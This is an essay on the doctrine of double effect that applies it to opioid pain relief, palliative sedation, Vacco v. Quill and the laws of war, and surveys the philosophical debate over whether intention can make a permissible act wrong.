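McIntyre also argues that if we can say the soldier intended only to protect his friends, we can say that a woman who kills herself intended only to end her suffering. I think the defenders have a good reply. If the woman takes an overdose and survives, her plan has failed, because she meant to end her suffering by dying. The soldier's plan doesn't fail if he survives, because his death was not his means of protecting his friends.

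The soldier's injuries raise a separate problem, because Moschella holds that it is always wrong to intend damage to anyone's health, even with their consent, and a body cannot absorb shrapnel without damage. To justify his act, she has to say that he intends his body to stop the shrapnel but does not intend to be wounded. The amputating surgeon needs a similar defence, perhaps that he intends to remove the diseased leg and only foresees that the patient will be left without a leg.

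## Double effect in medicine and war

The doctrine of double effect comes up most often in medicine and war. Doctors cite it to justify giving dying patients drugs that could shorten their lives, and writers on war cite it to justify bombing targets close to civilians. Both practices have detailed rules, and there is also evidence about how often the drugs shorten patients' lives.

### Pain relief that hastens death

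In the standard medical case, a patient dying of cancer is in severe pain. Her doctor can relieve it with morphine, but a large enough dose slows her breathing and can stop it. The doctrine lets the doctor give as much as the pain requires, even if he foresees that she will die sooner, because her death is not the means of relieving her pain. It does not let him give the same dose to kill her, even out of pity.

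The case assumes that pain relief often shortens life. Families can easily get that impression. *Effect of Opioids on Survival in Patients with Cancer* (Boland, 2022) explains that staff often start a continuous infusion of painkillers when a dying patient can no longer swallow tablets. The patient dies soon afterwards, as she would have anyway, but to the family it looks as if the infusion killed her.

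*Is regular systemic opioid analgesia associated with shorter survival in adult patients* (Boland, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015) reviews 13 studies of opioids (morphine and similar drugs) in people with days or weeks to live, most of whom had cancer. The table shows five of these studies, with doses converted to equivalent doses of morphine taken by mouth.

| Setting | Groups compared | Average survival |
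|---|---|---|
| British hospice, 238 patients (2000) | 28 whose dose rose sharply at the end of life; 210 whose dose rose little or not at all | 21 days; 16 days (not a significant difference) |
| Japanese palliative care unit, 209 patients (2001) | 45 on more than 240 mg over the last two days; 164 on less or none | No significant difference |
| Australian palliative care unit, 229 patients (2005) | 63 on 300 mg or more on the last day; 166 on less or none | 18 days; 12 days |
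| Thirteen American hospices, 725 patients (2006) | Those on less than 51 mg a day; those on 60 to 75 mg | 27 days; 12 days |
| Israeli hospice, 114 patients (2011) | 32 on more than 120 mg a day at admission; 53 on less; 29 on none | No difference after adjusting for other factors |

These studies can't show what the drugs caused. Nobody can ethically leave some dying patients in pain for comparison, so the researchers compared patients who needed different doses. The Australian team recorded the dose on the last day but counted survival from admission, so some patients may have reached high doses because they lived longer. In the American hospices, the patients on the lowest doses may have been less ill, and above that level survival did not keep falling as the dose rose. Boland and colleagues rated 11 of the 13 studies as very low in quality and the other two as low, and found no consistent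 link between opioids and survival. Seven years later, Boland reached the same conclusion about the last days of life.

The evidence is different for people who take opioids for months. In one study of 1,739 adults with advanced cancer, those on opioids died at about 1.6 times the rate of the others. The ratio fell to about 1.4 when the researchers adjusted for inflammation, which may be a sign of a more aggressive and painful cancer. Boland concludes that nobody yet knows whether the drugs or the disease explain the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a myth that opioids given for pain relief can be expected to hasten death. For the last days of life, a safer claim is that nobody has shown that they do.

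If pain relief rarely hastens death, doctors hardly need the doctrine to justify it. Anaesthesia also carries a small risk of death, and we think it permissible because the operation is worth the risk and the patient has agreed to it. Citing the doctrine may even do harm because, according to the encyclopedia, people who believe morphine will kill the patient may give too little of it.

The doctrine still forbids doctors from raising a dose in order to kill. A doctor who is trying to relieve pain stops raising the dose once the pain is under control, whereas one who is trying to kill continues. A record of the doses, like Terror Bomber's change of course, can therefore be good evidence of the doctor's aim.

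The principle of double effect also forbids carelessness, if we include the duty to minimise harm. McIntyre (2004), in *The Double Life of Double Effect*, criticises the idea that doctors can stop worrying about shortening a patient's life once she is dying. A patient who accepts some risk of dying sooner may still care a great deal about the weeks she has left. And as treatments improve, a risk that was once justified may no longer be, because the doctor could now relieve the same pain more safely.

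### Sedation without food or water

When painkillers are not enough, doctors sometimes sedate a dying patient until she is unconscious and keep her that way until she dies. In *Sedation in specialized palliative care*, 53 of 690 patients (8%) died during sedation. A Dutch guideline, which *Experiences and perceptions of continuous deep sedation* summarises, limits continuous deep sedation to the last weeks or days of life, and to cases where nothing else can control the patient's symptoms.

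McIntyre points out two ways in which sedating a dying patient to unconsciousness differs from ordinary pain relief. Drowsiness is usually an unwanted side effect of painkillers, but here unconsciousness is the doctors' means of ending the suffering. Doctors also often withhold food and fluids, with the agreement of the patient or someone who speaks for her. This may make no difference if she has only hours to live, but if she has several weeks, she will die of dehydration before the disease kills her.

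*Propofol for palliative sedation*, a systematic review from 2026, found no significant difference in survival between sedated patients and others. But sedated patients tend to be sicker beforehand, so the comparison can't show how sedation affected survival. It is also little evidence about someone who would otherwise have lived for weeks.

### *Vacco v. Quill*

Timothy Quill, two other New York doctors and three dying patients sued to challenge the state's ban on assisting suicide. New York let patients refuse life support even if they would die without it, but forbade doctors to prescribe lethal drugs to dying patients who did not depend on life support. The doctors argued that the state was treating similar people differently.

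In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), Chief Justice William Rehnquist rejected this argument on grounds of causation and intention. He wrote that a patient who refuses treatment dies of her disease, while one who takes a lethal drug dies of the drug. A doctor who stops treatment or gives strong painkillers may intend only to respect the patient's wishes or ease her pain. Rehnquist said the law distinguishes acting "because of" a result from acting "in spite of" it. He quoted another judge's example of General Eisenhower, who knew that many of the soldiers he sent to Normandy would die, but whose purpose was to free Europe from the Nazis.

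The doctors also asked why New York allowed sedation without food or water but banned lethal prescriptions. Rehnquist answered in a footnote that a state may permit such care even though it may have the foreseen but unintended "double effect" of hastening death. The phrase had appeared in 140 published American decisions before *Vacco v. Quill*, according to *In Incognito* (2005), but most of them had nothing to do with the ethical doctrine.

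The ruling supports the doctrine less than it may seem to. The justices asked only whether New York had a rational basis for its distinction, which is an easy test to pass, and they did not have to decide whether the doctrine is true. Rehnquist also wrote that a doctor who withdraws treatment intends, "or may so intend", only to respect the patient's wishes. He accepted that some doctors might intend the death, but thought that a state may rely on a reasonable general rule because it cannot know what each doctor intends.

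Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but called the differences in intention "illusory". Rehnquist had quoted testimony that a doctor who assists a suicide must intend the patient's death. Stevens replied that many patients who receive lethal drugs never take them and only want the sense of control that having them gives. The test of whether the plan has failed supports Stevens. If a doctor prescribes the drugs to give his patient that sense of control, and she dies of her illness without taking them, his plan has not failed. So some doctors who write lethal prescriptions do not intend anyone's death.

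In the same year, Quill, the lawyer Rebecca Dresser and the philosopher Dan Brock argued that applying the doctrine consistently would forbid sedation without food or water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that death is only a possible and unwanted side effect of high doses of painkillers, whereas this kind of sedation inevitably causes death, the patient often wants to die, and doctors withdraw life-prolonging treatment intending to hasten death.

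A doctor can know that death is inevitable without intending it, just as Strategic Bomber can be certain that the children will die without intending to kill them. The patient's wish to die does not show what the doctor intends either. The argument depends on why doctors withhold food and water. They don't need to do so to stop the suffering, because a sedated patient who received fluids would be just as unconscious and would live longer. If they withhold fluids because the patient refused them, or because fluids would do her no good, her death can be a side effect. If they withhold them so that her dying is not prolonged, they intend her death.

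Some doctors clearly think in the second way. McIntyre quotes one whose patient moaned for seventeen hours after sedation began. He complained that by following the guidelines he had "senselessly delayed" the end of her life. The doctrine would therefore forbid some cases of this practice and permit others, though they might look the same at the bedside. McIntyre thinks the doctrine can straightforwardly justify deep sedation only when the patient also receives life-sustaining treatment.

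Rules on sedation can make doctors' aims easier to judge. *Defining “Continuous Deep Sedation” Using Treatment Protocol* describes a Japanese guideline that prohibits deep sedation until death unless doctors regularly check that it is still necessary. A doctor who keeps checking whether he could let the patient wake up is not relying on her death. French law, by contrast, allows doctors to begin deep sedation when they withdraw life support.

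Rehnquist's second justification for withholding food and water was that a patient who refuses treatment dies of her disease. McIntyre observes that he presumed doctors don't intend the deaths they cause, and used this second argument to hold that they don't cause a death when they do intend it. But the doctrine forbids us to intend an innocent death even if we only allow it, as when a man lets his rich uncle choke to death. And the disease does not kill a patient who would have lived for weeks if she had received fluids. A better justification is that she has a right to refuse treatment, whatever her doctor intends.

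### When the patient wants to die

The doctrine concerns harms, and a dying patient in great pain may not regard an earlier death as a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even a secular version of the doctrine does not apply then. The doctrine would require the doctor to keep the risk of death as low as possible, which makes little sense if the doctor and patient both think death would be good for her. If she does not want to die sooner, the doctor may not decide for her that it would be a mercy. Her wishes seem to settle the matter in both cases.

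Catholic defenders of the doctrine would reject the first step. Moschella holds that life is a basic good whether or not the person living it still wants it, and so that a doctor who intends to end it does wrong even with the patient's consent. Her position is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept her theory. The comparative version of the doctrine faces a more serious problem, because it gives no obvious reason to count a death as a harm when the patient reasonably wants it.

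Many patients want relief and accept that it may shorten their lives, but would still prefer to live longer if they could do so in comfort. The doctrine of double effect fits their case well, because an earlier death would be a loss to them that their doctors should try to avoid.

McIntyre suggests dropping the ban on hastening death as a means in rare cases, where only sedation can relieve intense suffering and the patient has refused life-sustaining treatment and asks for help to die sooner. She admits that this leaves hard questions, such as whether the exception should cover people who are depressed or who cannot bear to depend on others. But the doctrine doesn't answer such questions either, because it has no standard for what counts as a serious enough reason.

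### The rules of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has rules for the kind of choice that Bratman's two bombers face. Many are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), and the main ones also bind states that never joined it, because they are customary law. The table compares six of these rules with the doctrine.

| Legal rule | What compliance depends on | Counterpart in the doctrine |
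|---|---|---|
| Do not direct attacks at civilians | What the attacker is aiming at | The ban on intending innocent deaths |
| Do not attack or threaten civilians mainly to spread terror | The attacker's purpose | The same ban, but only if the terror depends on killing or other serious harm |
| Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive | The harm and military advantage expected beforehand | Proportionality |
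| Take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm | What else the attacker could have done | None in Mangan's four conditions, though Walzer would add one |
| Give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians | Whether circumstances allowed a warning | None |
| Move your own civilians away from military targets | What the defending side could feasibly have done | None |

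Like the doctrine, the rule against terror depends on purpose. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The judges held that the prosecution had to prove he specifically intended to cause terror, not just that he knew his attacks were likely to cause it. Strategic Bomber's raid might frighten the town as much as Terror Bomber's, but it would not break this rule.

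To decide whether harm was excessive, the same judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. Neither the attacker's purpose nor the actual number of deaths decides this. A pilot who has good reason to think a school is empty has not broken the rule if it turns out to be full. He has broken it if he expects to kill a hundred children for a trivial target, even if his bombs miss.

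Proportionality in law is also narrower than in the doctrine. Under the law, an attacker must weigh the expected harm against the direct military advantage of the attack, and the same standard applies to both sides. Under the doctrine, the agent must have a serious enough reason, and a pilot fighting for an aggressor seems to have none. That may be the better moral standard, but it would make a poor law because each side usually thinks its own cause is just.

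The law requires several things that the doctrine's four conditions do not. Suppose Strategic Bomber could destroy the munitions plant just as well on a Sunday, but bombs it on a Monday, during lessons. He doesn't intend to kill the children, and the plant may be important enough to justify the deaths, so he could meet all four conditions. The law would still forbid the raid, because he could feasibly have waited. He must also warn the town unless circumstances prevent it, for example because a warning would let Enemy defend the plant. Enemy should have moved the school away from the plant to the extent feasible, but its failure to do so doesn't release the pilot from his own duties.

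In *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, Gould accepts that the difference between intending and foreseeing matters morally, but thinks the doctrine permits too much because it puts too much weight on intention. A defender of the doctrine can reply that giving a warning or attacking at a better time of day is just a way of minimising harm, so adding Walzer's demand to the doctrine would cover most of the attacker's duties. It would not cover the defending side's duties, because the doctrine judges only the person whose act has the two effects.

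### What decides these cases?

Critics such as Nancy Davis and McIntyre argue that the more specific duties provide all of the justification. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their argument, the proportionality condition in the doctrine of double effect requires only a good enough reason for causing the harm. The principles that specify what counts as a good enough reason in medicine or war explain why the act is permissible, and they do not come from the doctrine.

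McIntyre illustrates this with a professor who gives a weak essay a low mark. He foresees that the mark will discourage the student but does not intend it to. The mark is permissible because professors are supposed to mark essays on their quality, not because the discouragement was unintended. On another occasion, he might be right to discourage a student deliberately.

The ordinary medical case seems to work in the same way. If a dying patient is in severe pain and has agreed to take morphine, and her doctor has no safer way to relieve the pain, we already know that he may give it to her. The fact that he does not intend her death removes a possible objection but gives him no reason to treat her. McIntyre accepts that the doctrine can constrain doctors in this way and objects only when people treat it as the justification.

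The specific duties do depend partly on intention, however. The law forbids direct attacks on civilians however great the military advantage, but allows incidental harm to them if it is not excessive. Anyone who thinks the duties can be justified without the doctrine must explain this difference. One explanation is that intending to kill civilians is worse than accepting their deaths. Another is that an absolute ban works better in practice, because if exceptions were allowed, nearly every commander would claim one. Since both explanations fit the law, the law is not good evidence for the doctrine.

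To see whether the doctrine adds anything, we need a case in which someone fulfils every other duty with the wrong aim. In Gould's version of the two bombers, Terror Bomber attacks a genuine military target, but chooses it because bombing it will kill the civilians nearby. Suppose he has no safer way to destroy it, circumstances rule out a warning, and the expected deaths are not excessive. His raid then differs from Strategic Bomber's only in its purpose. Similarly, a doctor who gives exactly the dose the pain requires, but in order to kill, differs from a good doctor only in purpose.

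## Can an intention make a permissible act wrong?

The relevance of intention to permissibility is the claim that an otherwise permissible act can be wrong because of what the agent intends in doing it. Anyone who thinks that Gould's Terror Bomber acts wrongly, but that Strategic Bomber is permitted to fly exactly the same raid, accepts this claim.

McMahan's version of the claim that a bad intention can make a permissible act wrong covers a wide range of acts. Everyone agrees that intention can matter in special circumstances, such as when you have promised to act only with a certain intention, so one example of that kind doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The claim is only about bad intentions. Most people have assumed that these can make a permissible act wrong, but few have supposed that a good intention can make a wrong act permissible.

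McMahan wrote in 2009 that most moral philosophers had shared that assumption until about forty years earlier. As an editor of the journal *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, he read a number of papers by junior philosophers who dismissed the doctrine of double effect in a footnote, as a view no reasonable person could take seriously.

### Right acts and good motives

The idea behind most of the objections is older. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross considered a man who pays a debt only because he fears his creditor will sue him. Some people would say that the man did what was right, and others would deny it because his payment had no moral value. Ross argued that whether an act is right depends on what the person does, while whether it is morally good depends on the motive, so the debtor did the right thing even though his act was not morally good.

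Ross's main argument was that we can have a duty to do only what we are able to do, and nobody can produce a motive at a moment's notice. We can cultivate a sense of duty over years, but we can't act from it now if we don't have it. In *The General Nature of What Is Right*, a lecture published in 1939, he answered the objection that we sometimes do have the right motive and then ought to act from it. Suppose a man wants to help one person and to injure another. Ross agreed that he ought to do the helpful act, but the reason is that he thinks it will help, not that he would be acting out of love.

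Ross also argued that a duty to act from the sense of duty would be incoherent. A debtor who obeyed it would have to think "it is my duty to pay", but according to the theory his duty is to pay from a sense of duty. If we add "from a sense of duty" to his thought, the same problem arises again, without end. Crisp, in *The Right and the Morally Good*, a commentary on Ross, sees no contradiction, because a theory can require us to help people out of concern for them without requiring us to have the theory in mind when we help.

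Even if Ross is right, he has shown only that we have no duty to act from good motives. The view that intention affects permissibility requires only that we not act on certain intentions, and we can usually comply by not acting. An intention is also easier to change than a motive. Before take-off, for example, a pilot can decide which plan to follow even if he can't decide to stop hating the enemy.

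The American philosopher James Rachels applied Ross's division to intention. Jack visits his sick and lonely grandmother to cheer her up. Jill visits too and cheers her up just as much, but hopes for a place in the grandmother's will. Rachels thought they did the same thing, so if Jack acted rightly, Jill did too. Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, quotes his conclusion that good intentions do not redeem a wrong act, "neither can an impure heart make a right act wrong".

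*Medical Ethics*, a set of Pomona College course notes, replies that an accurate description of what people do has to mention their intentions, so Jack and Jill did different things. Perhaps they did, but it doesn't follow that Jill did anything wrong. Visiting her grandmother in the hope of an inheritance isn't admirable, but nothing forbids it. To test Rachels's conclusion, we need a Jill whose aim is wrong in itself. Suppose she visits to find out where her grandmother keeps the silver, intending to steal it later, but then falls ill and never gets the chance. It is much easier to think that she should not have made that visit, even though her grandmother enjoyed it.

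### Looking inward

Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks us whether he may bomb a military target next to a children's hospital. If his intention decides the matter, we have to say that he may if he would be aiming at the target, but not if he would be aiming at the children. Thomson found this absurd. To decide, he needs to know about the target, the children and the war, and he won't learn about them by examining himself. In *Intention and Permissibility*, by Scanlon and Dancy, Scanlon imagines the same conversation between a prime minister and an air force commander, and agrees with Thomson.

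Thomson describes a similar case of a patient in terrible pain who wants a lethal dose of painkiller. If the only available doctor would give it in order to kill, or can't tell what she would intend, the doctrine of double effect implies that the patient must go on suffering.

The doctor is a weaker example than the pilot. Frances Kamm, another critic of the doctrine, points out that doctors may deliberately cause a patient a lesser harm to secure her a greater good, for instance by causing her pain if nothing else will keep her from falling into a permanent coma. Kamm argues that they may also deliberately cause death when it is the lesser harm. So we might agree with Thomson about the doctor only because death is no longer a bad thing to aim at. As Frugé notes, this argument is less plausible for the pilot, because the people he kills are not the ones who benefit.

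McMahan replies that nobody has to discover what is permissible by inspecting her own intentions. Someone who wants to act permissibly usually hasn't formed an intention yet, and her conclusion about what is permissible will affect what she intends. But Terror Bomber already has a plan, and he might want to know whether it is permissible to drop the bombs in order to terrorise people by killing children. The answer is no, and Thomson agrees that this reason could not justify killing the children.

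We could tell a pilot who asks, "You may bomb it to destroy the target," without sounding absurd. But Thomson could still ask what "to destroy the target" adds, since a pilot who knows that the target is important enough to justify the raid seems to know everything he needs to decide whether to fly.

People sometimes need to examine their own intentions, because temptation distorts their judgement of the facts. *We don't torture* (Holton 2017) describes research on dieters who planned to freeze any leftovers immediately. They lost more weight than dieters who had only the goal of losing weight, but the advantage disappeared if they added a reason to the plan, because thinking about the reason led them to reconsider. Holton thinks that resolutions such as "I don't torture" protect us in the same way. He describes American government lawyers after 2001 who convinced themselves that physical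 torture required pain like that of organ failure. Such a resolution is about what we do intentionally, so we can't tell whether we are keeping it unless we know what we are trying to do.

Ross thought it wise to check our motives when a proposal is attractive, since we may be talking ourselves into it. But he held that finding a selfish motive does nothing to show that the act isn't our duty. Holton accepts that the need to look inward weakens Thomson's objection, but he doesn't think it restores the doctrine, because we don't think less of people who behave well without consulting any resolution. He suggests instead that our moral judgements are built on intentional acts such as murder and theft, so changing the intention usually changes the act.

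### The husband and the medicine

Thomson says Alfred may surely give his dying wife the only cure for her illness, even though he thinks it is poison and would give it to her in order to kill her.

McMahan answers that Alfred may give his wife the drug with an acceptable intention, but not with the intention of killing her. Thomson had anticipated this answer by stipulating that if Alfred gave it to her, he would do so to kill her. McMahan replies that what a person may do depends on his options, not on what he is willing to do. Otherwise Alfred could make an act permissible just by refusing to do anything better.

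This reply does not quite fit Alfred, because he can hardly give his wife the drug for a good reason while he believes that it is poison. But McMahan thinks that his false belief is a distraction. Suppose that another husband desperately wants to save his wife, but has good reason to think that the cure is poison. Thomson would say that he too may give it to her, which is just as odd, even though his intentions are excellent.

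McMahan's explanation is that "permissible" has several senses. An act can be permissible relative to the facts, the agent's evidence, or the agent's beliefs. Both husbands may give the drug relative to the facts, but neither may relative to their beliefs. Anyone who accepts all these senses has to say that "may Alfred give it to her?" has no single answer. So Alfred's case is a poor test of whether intention matters, because his beliefs also affect the answer.

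We would all want Alfred to go ahead. Thomson says if we thought this wrong, we ought to be ashamed of wanting it. McMahan supposes that the drug is so rare and expensive that Alfred has no duty to give it up for his wife. We should then *encourage* him to give it to her, even though he would think he was murdering her. McMahan holds that we are mainly responsible for our own acts and intentions, and have little reason to prevent an act that is wrong only because of someone else's intention.

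McMahan makes the same point about a commander who has correctly judged that a military target is important enough to justify destroying the hospital beside it. One of his two pilots would fly the raid for the right reason, but is incompetent and would probably be shot down or miss. The other is highly skilled, but would fly only to kill the people in the hospital and cause terror. McMahan thinks that the skilled pilot would act wrongly, but that the commander may send him anyway. Sending him would stain the pilot's moral record, and it may be worse for the victims to be wronged as well as killed, but the success of the mission matters much more. Similarly, McMahan would prevent 100 accidental deaths and one broken leg rather than stop 100 murders.

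This makes it much less absurd to say that intention can make an act wrong, because nobody has to let Alfred's wife die or call off a justified raid, but it also makes the claim less important. If other people have so little reason to prevent an act that is wrong only because of its intention, a critic can ask what calling the act impermissible adds, since we already agree that the agent is to blame. McMahan would answer that the wrongness gives the pilot a reason not to fly with that aim, even though it gives the commander very little reason to stop him.

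### Deciding and criticising

Scanlon uses his distinction between deciding by a principle and criticising by it to explain why intention seems to matter when he thinks it doesn't. Suppose you break a promise for profit. Afterwards, people can fairly criticise you for treating the profit as a good enough reason. But if you had asked them beforehand why you should keep the promise, they would have said that you had promised, not that you would be breaking it for profit.

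Scanlon says the same about terror bombing. The exceptions that war creates to the ban on killing cover attacks on military objectives, not attacks meant to frighten the public. A pilot who bombs civilians to frighten the public is reasoning badly, because he wrongly treats this as an exception. But the bombing is wrong because nothing justifies it. A raid on a munitions plant that would also demoralise the country is permissible exactly when it would be permissible as a raid on the plant alone.

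This explains why we needn't mention intention when something else already makes an act wrong. It doesn't show that intention never makes the difference, and Scanlon wrote that it was unclear whether a general argument for that claim could succeed.

In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon offered a more general argument, which resembles Ross's. A man is in mortal danger, and a woman who hates him would be happy to see him die. She rescues him only because his heir is her political opponent and would have more money for his campaign if the man died now. Someone who thinks intention matters might say she ought to have saved him for the right reason. Scanlon replies that questions of permissibility apply only to options we can choose between, and we can't choose what to see as a reason. If she doesn't see the man's need as a reason to help him, her only options are to save him for her own reason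 or leave him to die. She obviously may save him, so her intention can't make the rescue wrong.

McMahan answers that Scanlon has chosen the wrong example. It is not wrong to try to limit an opponent's campaign funds, or to save a life as a means of doing so. People who believe that intention matters need only say that we must not act for wrongful reasons, not that we must always act for the best one. Someone who refrains from stealing only because he fears prison has an acceptable reason, though not an admirable one.

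Scanlon's deeper point, that we can't simply choose our reasons, doesn't depend on the example. McMahan argues that this point proves too much. Suppose a man could easily save a stranger but would gain nothing by it, and her need doesn't strike him as a reason to help. By Scanlon's argument, he can't choose to save her, so it can't be wrong for him to let her die. McMahan thinks it plainly is wrong, because the man could have thought harder about what he was doing. Similarly, a pilot can think about why he might bomb a target and decide what he is bombing it for. Cavanaugh (2014) points out in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended* that Scanlon accepts that we can be blamed for things outside our control, so it also seems odd for him to make permissibility depend on choice.

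Cavanaugh finds a different reply in Aquinas. In Aquinas's example, a man has a duty to give alms but will do so only to show off. Aquinas says that the man sins whether or not he gives, but only because of his own vanity. Cavanaugh would therefore tell Scanlon's rescuer to go ahead, and would call her act obligatory but defective, as we should expect from a defective agent. This avoids the absurd advice, but an act that is both obligatory and defective is very close to what Ross would call a right act from a bad motive.

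### Do the victims have a complaint?

Kamm argues that if Strategic Bomber would have been allowed to drop the same bombs as Terror Bomber, the people Terror Bomber kills can't point to anything *affecting them* as a reason why he should not drop them. In her view, they have no right that he act only for good reasons. Warren Quinn, by contrast, thought that our rights protect us more strongly against harms people intend than against harms they merely foresee.

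McMahan tests Kamm's argument on a distinction that she accepts, between killing someone and letting him die. Suppose that a man's enemy is about to murder him. You could stop the murder by shooting her, but your gun's recoil would break several of your bones, which is enough to excuse you from helping. You are unusually generous and would normally accept the injury. But the man's organs could save several other people, so you let him die for their sake. Anyone who thinks that intention is irrelevant should agree that you may do this. Then you realise that his enemy might damage the organs, so you shoot the man in the head yourself, even though this breaks your bones.

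The man would have died at the same time anyway, so he can't say that you made things worse for him. By Kamm's reasoning he seems to have no complaint, yet it seems clear that you may not shoot him. (Jim may perhaps shoot a villager who is about to die, but he can't save that villager.) McMahan concludes that if the man has a right that you not kill him, even when being killed makes him no worse off, victims could also have a right that people not kill them intentionally.

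Kamm might reply that the two cases are not parallel, because who shoots a man is a fact about what happens to him, while a pilot's reason for bombing a plant is a fact only about the pilot. McMahan's example doesn't rule out this reply, but it does show that Kamm can't reject the relevance of intention merely because the victims end up equally badly off.

### When the cases really match

Uwe Steinhoff thinks the feeling that Terror Bomber does something worse fades when the two cases really match. His two arsonists, Alan and Bobby, match except that only Bobby needs the death to earn his fee, and that difference hardly seems to matter.

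The usual pair of bombers is not so well matched. In *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, Di Nucci points out that Bratman allows that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option. The pilots then differ in their options as well as their intentions. We can remove this difference by supposing that both pilots can hit both targets, and that both believe destroying the plant and killing the children would each weaken the enemy. But then it is puzzling that one of them aims at the children at all, and we may disapprove of him for making a gratuitous choice.

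If Terror Bomber instead believes that only the deaths would help, his choice makes sense, but Strategic Bomber might have done the same if he had shared that belief. Di Nucci thinks this is a problem for anyone who condemns only one of them. The problem seems minor, because plenty of honest people would steal if desperate enough, and we don't treat them as thieves. Di Nucci also reports testing the supposed intuition experimentally and finding no evidence for it.

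FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, defends double effect by giving up the claim about matched cases. He thinks Rachels and Thomson misunderstood the role of intention in the doctrine by applying the doctrine to particular acts, such as one pilot's raid, rather than to *types* of act, such as bombing the munitions plant. On his account, a type of act is permissible if someone could do it for a good enough end without intending anything forbidden as a means. Bombing the plant meets this test because a good pilot could do it to destroy the plant, so Terror Bomber's raid on the plant is also permissible, whatever he intends. Bombing a school with no military target nearby fails the test, because a pilot who did it to win the war would have to intend the deaths.

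FitzPatrick's view avoids the absurd results about doctors and pilots. He now agrees with Scanlon about the matched bombers, but they still disagree about ordinary terror bombing. FitzPatrick rules it out because anyone who tried to justify it would have to justify intending the deaths.

Frugé objects that if a *possible* good intention makes an act permissible, a possible bad one should make it impermissible. The same raid would then be both, because a pilot with either intention could fly it. FitzPatrick can give a good answer. We need only one adequate justification to show that an act is permissible, just as we need only one valid proof to establish a theorem. Bad reasons for the raid no more count against it than bad proofs count against the theorem.

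Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, concludes that Scanlon's criticism is valid only against the absolute version of the doctrine. He notes that none of the critics he discusses defends that version. However, Thomson's objection about looking inward applies to both the absolute and comparative versions. Suppose a raid would save enough lives to justify causing deaths as a side effect, but not enough to justify causing them as a means. Both versions would then permit Strategic Bomber to fly the raid but forbid Terror Bomber from doing so.

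### The trolley, the bridge and the loop

A runaway trolley is heading for five people trapped on the track. In the original case, a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In another case, she can stop it only by pushing a large man into its path. Many people think she may turn the trolley but may not push the man, and the doctrine of double effect offers a neat explanation. The death of the man on the side track is a side effect, because the five would still survive if he jumped clear. But if the large man jumped clear, the five would die, so the bystander needs the trolley to hit him.

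Thomson designed the loop case to undermine this explanation. The side track now curves round and rejoins the main track on the far side of the five. If the one man were not there, the trolley would go round the loop and kill the five from behind, but his body will stop it.

| Case | If the one man gets clear | Thomson's verdict in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Side track | The five survive | The bystander may turn the trolley |
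| Man pushed | The five die | She may not push him |
| Loop | The five die | She may turn the trolley |

Thomson argued that an extra bit of track couldn't make a major moral difference, so if the bystander may turn the trolley in the original case, she may also turn it in the loop case. If Thomson is right, the bystander may kill a man as a means of saving the five. Scanlon shares Thomson's reaction to the loop case.

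McMahan doesn't find it acceptable to turn the trolley in the loop case. He thinks that people who do are influenced by how much it looks like the original case, and he adds a detail that makes it look more like pushing a man into the trolley's path. After turning the trolley, the bystander discovers that she has time to free the man on the loop. In the original case she would obviously have to free the man on the side track. In the loop case she needs the man's body to stop the trolley, so if she frees him the five will die. McMahan thinks that she must free him anyway, and that keeping him there would be morally no different from pushing him into the trolley's path. If she may not keep him there, it is hard to see how she could be allowed to send the trolley towards him in order to hit him.

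Kamm defends turning the trolley in the loop case in another way, by denying that the bystander intends the man to be hit. She compares the bystander to someone who gives a party to have fun. The host would not give the party if she had to clean up alone, but she expects her guests to feel obliged to help. She gives it *because* they will feel obliged, but not *in order to* make them feel obliged. Perhaps the bystander likewise turns the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him. The comparison seems weak, because the party can still be fun if nobody helps to clean up, whereas turning the trolley achieves nothing if it misses the man. McMahan thinks that Michael Otsuka has refuted Kamm's argument.

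So the parties disagree partly about what the bystander intends and partly about which of the other two cases the loop case resembles. Thomson and Scanlon start from the track, and McMahan starts from the use of the man's body. Neither resemblance settles the matter, because the question is which one is morally important.

The loop case is also a problem for Scanlon. He suggests that we can't justify killing someone by the benefits his death would bring to others. This rule would explain why we may not kill a healthy man for his organs, but it would also forbid the bystander to turn the trolley in the loop, which Scanlon thinks is permissible. He acknowledges that the rule may have to be weaker and more complicated.

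In 2008 Thomson changed her mind about the original case, arguing that people may not impose on a stranger a sacrifice they would refuse to make themselves. The bystander would not give up her own life for the five, so she may not take the man's. If Thomson is right, the extra bit of track still makes no difference, but only because it is wrong to turn the trolley in either case. The loop would then no longer be a counterexample to the view that intention matters.

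### Terrorism without intention

The traditional explanation of what is wrong with terrorism is that terrorists intend to kill innocent people, while soldiers who bomb a munitions plant in a just war do not. McMahan argues that anyone who rejects this explanation has trouble finding another.

People who deny that intention affects permissibility can consistently take either of two positions, but neither is attractive. Jonathan Bennett accepted that terror bombing could be all right if the bomber considered the cost to civilians and looked for less lethal alternatives, and he demanded the same of Strategic Bomber. Others treat foreseen killing as strictly as intended killing, which in practice rules out nearly all modern war. Thomson originally said that terror bombing is mostly or always unnecessary. On that view it is wrong only because it doesn't work, and many military leaders have thought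 that it did. McMahan thinks that her later view of the trolley implies pacifism in practice, unless morality is different in wartime.

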